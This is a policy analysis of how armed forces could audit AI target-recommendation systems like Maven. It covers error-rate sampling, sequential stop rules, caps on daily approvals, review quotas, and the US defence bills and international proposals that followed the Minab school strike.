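The sample has to come from the list the force is about to use, at its current threshold. If the force operates in ten districts, 299 cases spread across all of them show only that the average error rate is low enough. Showing the same for each district would take 2,990 cases in total. A short list needs a slightly smaller sample. On a list of 1,000, it takes 258 clean cases to be 95% sure that fewer than ten names are wrong. To be equally sure that none are wrong takes 950, nearly the whole list.

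If each investigation takes four hours, 299 cases would take twelve analysts ten ten-hour days. A large force preparing a campaign would struggle to call that infeasible. Checking 2,995 cases in the same time would take 120 analysts, and the force could reasonably answer that those analysts would protect more civilians by reviewing the actual targets instead.

### Stopping when errors pass a limit

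A fixed-size audit wastes effort if the first few cases are already bad. In a sequential test, reviewers check the evidence after each case and stop as soon as the result is clear. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to tests of anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. A US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for when to end an experiment early. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised one in 1943, and American officials thought it useful enough to keep secret for a time. Factory inspectors already had a simpler version, published in 1929. They tested a small sample from each batch and took a larger one only in borderline cases.

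Suppose a force would accept a list in which 1% of recommendations are wrong but not one in which 5% are, and it tolerates about a 5% risk of mistaking one for the other. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each wrong recommendation multiplies the ratio by 5 (5% divided by 1%), and each right one multiplies it by 0.96 (95% divided by 99%). The force stops approving recommendations from the list if the ratio reaches 19, and passes the list if the ratio falls to 1/19.

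The list passes if the first 72 cases are all right. It fails if two of the first 8 cases are wrong, three of the first 48, or four of the first 88. On average, this test would need roughly 80 cases if the true error rate were 5% and 110 if it were 1%, while a fixed-size test with the same risks of a wrong result would need about 180. The first test can take longer if the true rate is between 1% and 5%.

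The force could start a new test each time the list passes. A list with an error share of 1% would then fail about one test in 20 by chance, so commanders should expect occasional needless stops.

Wojton and colleagues found that American defence testers had made little use of sequential methods in recent years, although these could save time and money. The methods are hard to apply when scoring a result takes longer than the gap between tests, or when assessors disagree about what happened. Both problems would be common after air strikes. Auditing recommendations before the attack avoids some of the delay, because assessors don't have to reach a bombed building to identify it.

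A failed test strengthens the duty to verify the targets that remain on the list. A force that learns a list is worse than it thought, and keeps approving names from it without another check, could hardly say that it was doing everything feasible. This assumes that the remaining targets can wait, so a stop should apply only to the list, area or data source that failed. The force should still be free to act on urgent threats, such as a launcher that a drone crew can see preparing to fire.

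Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, instead proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system in comparable missions and lead to an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, where developers stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than agreed.

A rule like this takes effect only after people have died, and its threshold would be hard to set. If 0.5% of 13,500 strikes hit the wrong target (an invented rate), there would be about 67 mistakes, and stopping for each one would suspend the system almost permanently. But a statistical test alone would miss some of the worst errors. If the Minab school had been the only mistake on a list of 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1%, and a random audit of 299 targets would have had only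 a 30% chance of including it. A force that wants to avoid both high error rates and rare disasters needs a statistical rule and an incident rule.

### How many targets a staff can review in a day

If each target needs a certain amount of review, the number of reviewers limits the pace:

daily limit = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ (minutes per review × independent reviews per target)

Forty reviewers working ten hours a day have 24,000 minutes between them. If each target gets two 30-minute reviews, they can review 400 targets a day. If their commander wants 1,000 a day, each review shrinks to 12 minutes, and at 3,000 a day, to four. Keeping 30-minute reviews at 1,000 targets a day would take 100 reviewers.

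The 30-minute figure is an assumption and doesn't come from the law. A force could find its own figure by running exercises with planted errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. A reasonable minimum would be the point after which extra minutes don't catch many more errors. Waiting for a new satellite image doesn't use up a reviewer's time, but it does delay the decision on the target.

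*Flow-by-Flow* states the same constraint for any institution that reviews AI output, as volume × time per item ≤ capacity, and explains why managers may not notice that they have broken it. In an example with invented rates, 5% of recommendations are wrong. At 400 targets a day, reviewers spend 30 minutes on each and catch 60% of the errors, so they catch 12 and miss 8. At 1,000 a day, they spend 12 minutes on each and catch 40%, so they catch 20 and miss 30. A supervisor who sees only the caught errors would think that review had improved.

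There is some evidence that professionals become more lenient under this kind of pressure. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

An armed force can reduce its own review load by raising the approval threshold or sending fewer targets to review, whereas a patent office can't control how many applications arrive. A pace limit is therefore more feasible for an armed force than for the open institutions that *Flow-by-Flow* mainly covers. The ICRC has proposed limiting the number of engagements an autonomous weapon may carry out, and a cap on daily approvals would apply a similar idea to software that recommends targets to people.

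Some civilian regulators do set numerical limits on how much careful checking one person may do. In the United States, people who screen cervical smears for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, according to the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations. That works out to an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who works four hours may examine only 50. Laboratories must record each person's slides and hours, set an individual limit based on that person's performance and reassess it at least every six months. The maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, has proposed a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides, or six minutes each.

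The comparison is useful because screeners, like target reviewers, look for rare abnormalities in a long series of mostly normal cases. But everything a screener needs is on the slide, whereas a target reviewer may have to ask for more evidence. The 4.8 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long reviewing a target should take, though the regulation shows that a government can enforce a limit without knowing the ideal one.

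### Designs for a review quota

A daily limit leaves reviewers enough time but doesn't ensure that they use it well. A review quota can require a minimum number of minutes, new evidence, or proof that reviewers catch errors.

| Quota | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per target | Prevents approvals in seconds | A reviewer can leave the file open and do nothing |
| Independent second source | Brings in evidence that the software lacked | The source may have copied the first, and sensors are scarce |
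| Blind re-review of a sample | Shows how many errors reviewers miss | Catches few errors itself if the sample is small |
| Planted test cases | Measures each reviewer's catch rate | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Review scaled to risk | Puts time where it helps most | Depends on calibrated scores |

The independent source probably does most to reduce errors. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors, a mediocre reviewer (a d′ of 1) let 74 wrong ones through, and a second, similar reviewer cut this to 55. If the force instead required a source that confirms 90% of lawful targets and 10% of protected ones, with mistakes unrelated to the reviewer's, only about seven wrong recommendations would remain. The error share would be about 1%, compared with 6% after two reviewers. The source would also reject about 85 lawful targets that the first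 reviewer had approved, twice as many as a second reviewer would.

In a blind re-review, a second person examines the file without seeing the first decision or the software's score. The rules for cervical smears similarly require another qualified person to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners judged negative. The laboratory chooses these cases at random, includes patients at higher risk, and must finish the second look before it reports the results. A force could re-review a tenth of its approved targets before attacking any of them.

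Comparing two blind reviews can also give an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two people independently check the same 500 files. One finds 30 wrong recommendations, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%, so the 24 errors they found in all are probably about 40% of the total. That makes about 60 errors. Together the reviewers found 42 and missed about 18. If both tend to overlook the same kind of error, the true total is higher.

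### Spending a limited review budget

Several recent papers study which cases people should check when they can't check everything. In the simplest approach, the software accepts cases above an upper threshold, rejects cases below a lower one, and sends the rest to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored, tests this approach in simulations of 10,000 cases. The first reviews improved precision sharply, and further ones added less and less. When people could review at most 20% of cases, the best attainable F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was about 0.93.

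Muric and Minton assume that the scores are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes, and neither assumption is safe in targeting. Automatic acceptance would also conflict with the duty to verify each target. The method is better suited to deciding which files get extra review beyond a minimum that applies to all.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how bad they are. If they were equally bad, review would help most with cases scored near 50%, the most uncertain ones. But suppose attacking a wrong target is 20 times as bad as sparing a right one. At a score of *p*, approving without review has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − *p*), and rejecting without review has an expected harm of *p*. A perfect review prevents the smaller of these harms, and this benefit is largest at a score of about 95%. A force that reviewed only files scored near 50% would miss the cases where review helps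 most.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a case's priority should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, what the review costs, and whether a reviewer could do anything about the error. On its benchmark of AI answers, ranking by all four factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure when people could review 20% of the answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

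For example, suppose one file concerns a house with 20 residents and has a score of 95%. If the recommendation is wrong, all 20 die for no military gain, so the expected toll is one person. An hour spent checking a phone record would catch half of such errors and save half a life on average. Another file concerns an isolated lorry with two people in it and has a score of 80%, so the expected toll is 0.4. If an hour's work would catch only a tenth of the errors, it would save 0.04 of a life on average. Reviewers should check the house first, although the lorry is four times as likely to be a mistake.

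*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a threshold for checking as results come in. An expert checks every decision scored below the threshold and a random few of those above it. When a spot check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises sharply, because that error stands for many others that nobody checked. When an ordinary check finds an error below the threshold, the threshold drops slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape checking settles near a limit the user chose. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the cases arise, so it should hold even if an enemy changes its behaviour.

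But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. Its margin is (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of errors, where *η* sets how fast the threshold moves and *γ* is the share of high-scoring cases that get a spot check. If both are 0.05, the margin is one percentage point after 4,000 errors but 40 points after 100, which is no real assurance. Gibbs and colleagues offer another measure for cases with few errors. They also assume that the expert always corrects an error. In targeting, their method could choose which files get a second, deeper review, and its spot checks would cover some high-scoring files too.

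Better allocation won't make up for a severe shortage of reviewers. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that directs a shared budget of human checks towards the tasks where the AI's reliability is hardest to estimate. The method was as accurate as spreading the checks evenly, with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. With savings of that size, a force that has a quarter of the reviewers it needs would still have far too few.

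### Arguments against fixed limits

Audits need to establish the truth about a target, but the ICRC points out that uncertainty, rapid change and deliberate deception in war make reliable data extremely difficult to obtain. An audit can still produce a range. If investigators check 299 cases, find 270 right and 5 wrong, and can't settle the other 24, the error share in the sample is between about 2% and 10%. Since the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, the force should plan for the higher figure. Some forces would fail a strict standard only because they know too little about their targets, but that is a reason to collect more evidence before attacking.

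Reviewers may also meet quotas without reviewing carefully. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee that almost any limit below 100 slides would be an improvement, but that adjusting the numbers alone was not enough. Minimum times are especially easy to meet without thinking. Quotas that measure results are harder to fake, because a reviewer who clicks through the files will miss the planted errors. Even these can fail if commanders ignore the scores or punish reviewers who reject too many targets.

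Some people propose to solve the shortage of reviewers by having one AI system check another. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that a fallible checker itself needs checking. This is a good reason not to let software replace the required human review, but a weaker one against software that can only send files back for another look, because it can't add a wrong target to the list. However, reviewers may look less carefully at the files it lets through.

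Urgent attacks need different rules. A launcher that will drive away in ten minutes can't wait for two 30-minute reviews. At the Iran campaign's average of about 105 dynamic targets a day, two ten-minute reviews of each would take 2,100 of the 24,000 minutes in the example, so a force could keep a few reviewers free for them and still apply the full quota to planned targets. It would need extra reviewers on standby because urgent targets arrive in bursts. The rules would also need a strict definition of urgency, based on what the target is about to do. Otherwise, commanders could call any target urgent when the queue grew long.

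The most serious objection to a slower pace is that it can lead to deaths. A fair comparison should use the same targets at both speeds. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 targets contain 50 errors. Working through them in one day leaves 30 errors undetected, and working through 400 a day leaves 20. The slower pace prevents ten wrong attacks but delays 600 targets by a day or two, or 60 for each wrong attack prevented.

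Whether this is worth it depends on what the delayed targets would do in the meantime. If most of them are storehouses and empty headquarters, the delay does little harm, and the slower pace looks feasible. If many are missile batteries that will fire the next day, the faster pace might save more people, and the law would probably allow it for those batteries. A commander can often avoid this choice by reviewing the most dangerous targets first, unless there are more of those than the staff can review, which could happen in the opening days of a major war. A force that expects such a war can use the years before it to review the targets it already knows about.

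## Have any armed forces adopted such limits?

No armed force appears to have published a maximum error rate, a cap on daily approvals or a minimum review time for targets that software recommends. The published rules mostly require a person to make the decision but rarely specify how much time or evidence that person needs. Forces may have stricter limits that they keep secret.

Some armed forces have capped the civilian deaths an officer may accept in a strike, but these caps don't address whether the target itself is right. The closest thing to a limit on wrong targets is the internal American rule that staff must review developed targets every three to five years. One agency reportedly fell far behind on these reviews. If 1% of military sites passed into civilian use each year, the made-up rate used earlier, about 5% of the records would be wrong after five years without review.

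### What American policy covers

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that phrase has never had a clear definition. In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), campaigners led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation object that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

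The directive covers weapons that have some autonomy, so it largely excludes software such as Maven, which suggests targets for a commander to approve. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that extending the directive to planning software would be a "big change". Congress already requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, but software outside the directive needs no waiver.

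The Pentagon also has policies for preventing civilian harm. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that these policies formally remain in force, but that the resources for carrying them out have shrunk drastically since early 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions.

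Instead of limiting Maven, the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding and spread it across the military. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that the military was still investigating the strike on the school in Minab at the time.

The directive sets no limit on pace either. In a court filing in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. At that rate of 500 targets a day, giving each one two 30-minute reviews would take 50 people ten hours a day. Many of the targets were probably on file long before the war, so people could have reviewed them earlier, but no published rule required those reviews.

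### What changed after Minab

CENTCOM has changed its targeting procedures since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. CENTCOM has also added more open-source material, including on civilian activity near targets, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

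These changes improve the process but don't set a limit on errors or pace. CENTCOM does not appear to have published how many wrong entries the new checks have found, or how many old entries remain to be checked.

The second AI check is independent of the first only if it uses different data. If the software rereads the database that produced the recommendation, it will treat an outdated label as confirmed. Open sources are an improvement because they come from outside the intelligence system. The Minab school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so checking open sources would probably have raised a warning.

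A search that finds no trace of civilian use is harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of the old "military" records in a district describe sites that are now civilian, 90% of those sites have a public trace such as a website, and military sites never have one. If the software finds no trace, the chance that the site is civilian falls from 10% to about 1%. In a poor rural district where only 20% of civilian sites, such as schools and clinics, have a trace, it falls only to about 8%. Officers who treat the two results alike will be far too confident that sites in the second district are military.

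An armed group could also create a false trace by listing a weapons depot online as a clinic. A check that only sends files back to an analyst limits this danger, because the analyst can look for other evidence before deciding.

If the same language model writes the recommendation and checks it, it may also misread an ambiguous report the same way both times. Giving the checking model only the raw sources, without the recommendation, would help. It is not publicly known whether Maven works this way.

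Another gap resembles the failure before the strike, when an analyst's 2019 note about the site never reached the target database. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so after a warning in Maven, the old label stays until someone at the responsible agency changes it. Unless CENTCOM requires every warning to lead to a correction, the same wrong entry could come up again in another system. Some defence officials still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

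### Two defence bills

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act, and both chambers have written AI provisions for the 2027 version. The House had passed its bill by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, *S. 4784* (2026), came out of committee on June 15, but the full Senate had not passed it by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers then have to agree on one text, which usually passes in December or January. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no agreed text, so none of these provisions appears to be law yet.

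The table compares the two versions with the limits that the arithmetic calls for.

| Limit | Senate committee's text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum error share | None. Testers must confirm that systems work as intended in realistic conditions | None. The Pentagon must match testing to the risk |
| Maximum targets per day | None | None |
| Minimum review of each target | None. Staff must learn to question and override the software | None. The Pentagon must write rules on human intervention |
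| Records of how software chose a target | Data and logic behind the choice | "Appropriate" traceability |
| Response to errors | A repository of failures and near misses | A programme for reporting incidents |

The Senate text's requirement to keep records may matter most, because without them nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted attacks.

The House clause applies most directly to decision-support systems. The draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers software for "target development" and "engagement recommendation". The Pentagon would have a year to write the new policy and wouldn't have to suspend any current programme in the meantime, so Maven could continue as it is. It would then have to tell Congress twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

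The same draft does set a numerical target for speed. New AI models should be available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The audit of 299 cases described earlier would take twelve analysts a third of that time and would cover only one area. It is unclear whether Maven would count as a shared platform under this clause.

Neither repository would necessarily record a strike like the one in Minab, the best-known error of the war. Just Security observes that most of the proposals track technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on the software. Maven handled the school correctly given the records it had, so a repository that logged only malfunctions could omit the strike.

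Both bills also rely heavily on the judgment of the person who approves the target. At a hearing on September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to Just Security, the bills do not address how much independent judgment operators can exercise if they have to validate hundreds of recommendations in a short time.

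### What the separate bills would add

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill introduced by Representatives Beyer and Barrett that would turn the Pentagon's existing policy on human oversight into law. Sen. Kelly's office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* describes another that would define "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to understand, supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force. That is more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but an officer with 20 seconds per file can intervene and will still miss most errors.

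Senator Gillibrand's bill explicitly covers decision-support systems. It counts "lethal targeting support" as a high-consequence decision, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), and would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. This is a simple way to scale review to risk, but how well it worked would depend on how closely the software's confidence matched its accuracy. Software as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental program would not mark its errors as uncertain.

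A bill by Senators Kelly and Cotton would require the Pentagon to find out when AI improves its personnel's performance and when it worsens it. The bill sets no limit, but it could lead the Pentagon to measure the share of errors that military reviewers catch, which every sensible limit depends on.

Only one of the bills, Senator Slotkin's, seems to contain a test based on an error rate. It would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defence secretary could waive the ban for up to a year at a time. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, the secretary would have to certify that there were extraordinary circumstances and that the system's chance of producing a result "inconsistent with commander intent" was no higher than the documented error rate of trained people doing the same work.

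An early version of Maven would have failed such a test. Just Security cites early trials in which the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Extending the test to decision-support systems would therefore have some effect, but it has three weaknesses.

- A missile that destroys the building the commander chose arguably produces the intended result, even if the building is a school. The test should ask whether the target was lawful.
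- The documented error rate of people is unreliable, since the official record in Iraq missed most of the strikes in which reporters found civilian deaths.
- The test ignores volume, so a system that passed could still cause more mistakes by allowing more attacks.

The Senate committee adopted a similar ban on autonomous weapons without the waiver. This makes the ban stricter but removes the error-rate test.

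### Who objects in Washington

Just Security writes that the American military tends to resist any restriction on the pace or scale of its operations, and the Senate committee itself urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Retired Air Force lieutenant general Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he warned that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities, and that it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improved.

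Bender's point is a good argument against writing a fixed number of minutes or targets into a statute, but a much weaker one against a limit that depends on measured performance. If tests with planted errors showed that reviewers now caught 90% of mistakes in ten minutes instead of thirty, a cap based on the catch rate would rise without any new law.

A limit on pace may also sacrifice less military advantage than its opponents assume. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". American forces hit about 13,000 targets in Iran, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. One war isn't enough evidence to judge what a slower campaign would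 have achieved, and speed could matter more in the first days of a war against a stronger enemy. But if the last few thousand strikes brought little advantage, a commander would struggle to argue that checking those targets more slowly was not feasible.

Other critics think the bills don't go far enough. ARI has warned that the House draft doesn't match the scale of the change in warfare, and wants a person to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That proposal comes closer to a review quota than anything in the two defence bills, though a commander would still decide how much time is enough. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to put robust guardrails in the final act.

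### Israel and Europe

Israel's stated rules are stricter than the American directive in one respect, because they apply directly to recommendations from software. They require an analyst's independent examination and an officer's approval, but there is no published minimum for time or sources. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a file could therefore record the same approval as one who spends an hour. The rule would be much easier to enforce if the file also had to show what new evidence the analyst had used.

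Most of the specific figures that European forces have made public are about speed. Britain tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes and help double the army's lethality. Neither this claim nor the European general's goal of 3,000 targets a day came with a publicly stated maximum error rate.

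### UN talks, the Red Cross and the campaigns

International talks have dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, which governments discuss under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Decision-support systems don't fit easily into those talks because a person formally decides on each attack. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments could add these systems to the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or make no special arrangement. They recommend that governments consider whether a separate process is needed, and they acknowledge that the choice will depend on political will.

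The existing talks build on years of work on human control, but they focus mainly on what a machine may do without a person. For software like Maven, the harder questions are how many files a person can check and where the evidence came from. A separate process could start with those questions, but it would need a forum and enough governments willing to take part.

The UN General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in resolution 79/239, in December 2024. Resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges among governments and other groups in Geneva in June 2026, but these set no binding limits. There are also several voluntary declarations, including an American one from 2023 on responsible military use of AI and one from a Paris summit on human control. Human Rights Watch objects that the declarations' abstract language of "responsibility" could obscure governments' existing duties under the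 law of armed conflict.

The ICRC has recommended that forces conduct reviews after attacks, and re-test or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. This is the closest of the international proposals to a stop rule, but it leaves each force to decide how much doubt justifies re-testing or suspension. A force could settle that in advance with the kind of sequential test described earlier.

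Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, goes further and wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments adopt rules on data, human control and transparency. One of its conditions is that the speed and scale of operations stay within the "cognitive capacities" of the people using the software. A force could turn this principle into a daily limit by measuring how many files its reviewers can check before they start to miss more errors.

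Many governments consider military AI a strategic necessity and would fear falling behind rivals that ignored a moratorium. The moratorium's scope is also uncertain. If "basis" means the only evidence, a force could comply by adding a brief human check. If it means any contribution, the ban could cover an analyst who uses software to search satellite images and then verifies every result, a use described in Just Security as adding little risk. A moratorium could also lead to more civilian deaths if the software made fewer mistakes than the analysts who would replace it, although no force has published evidence that it does.
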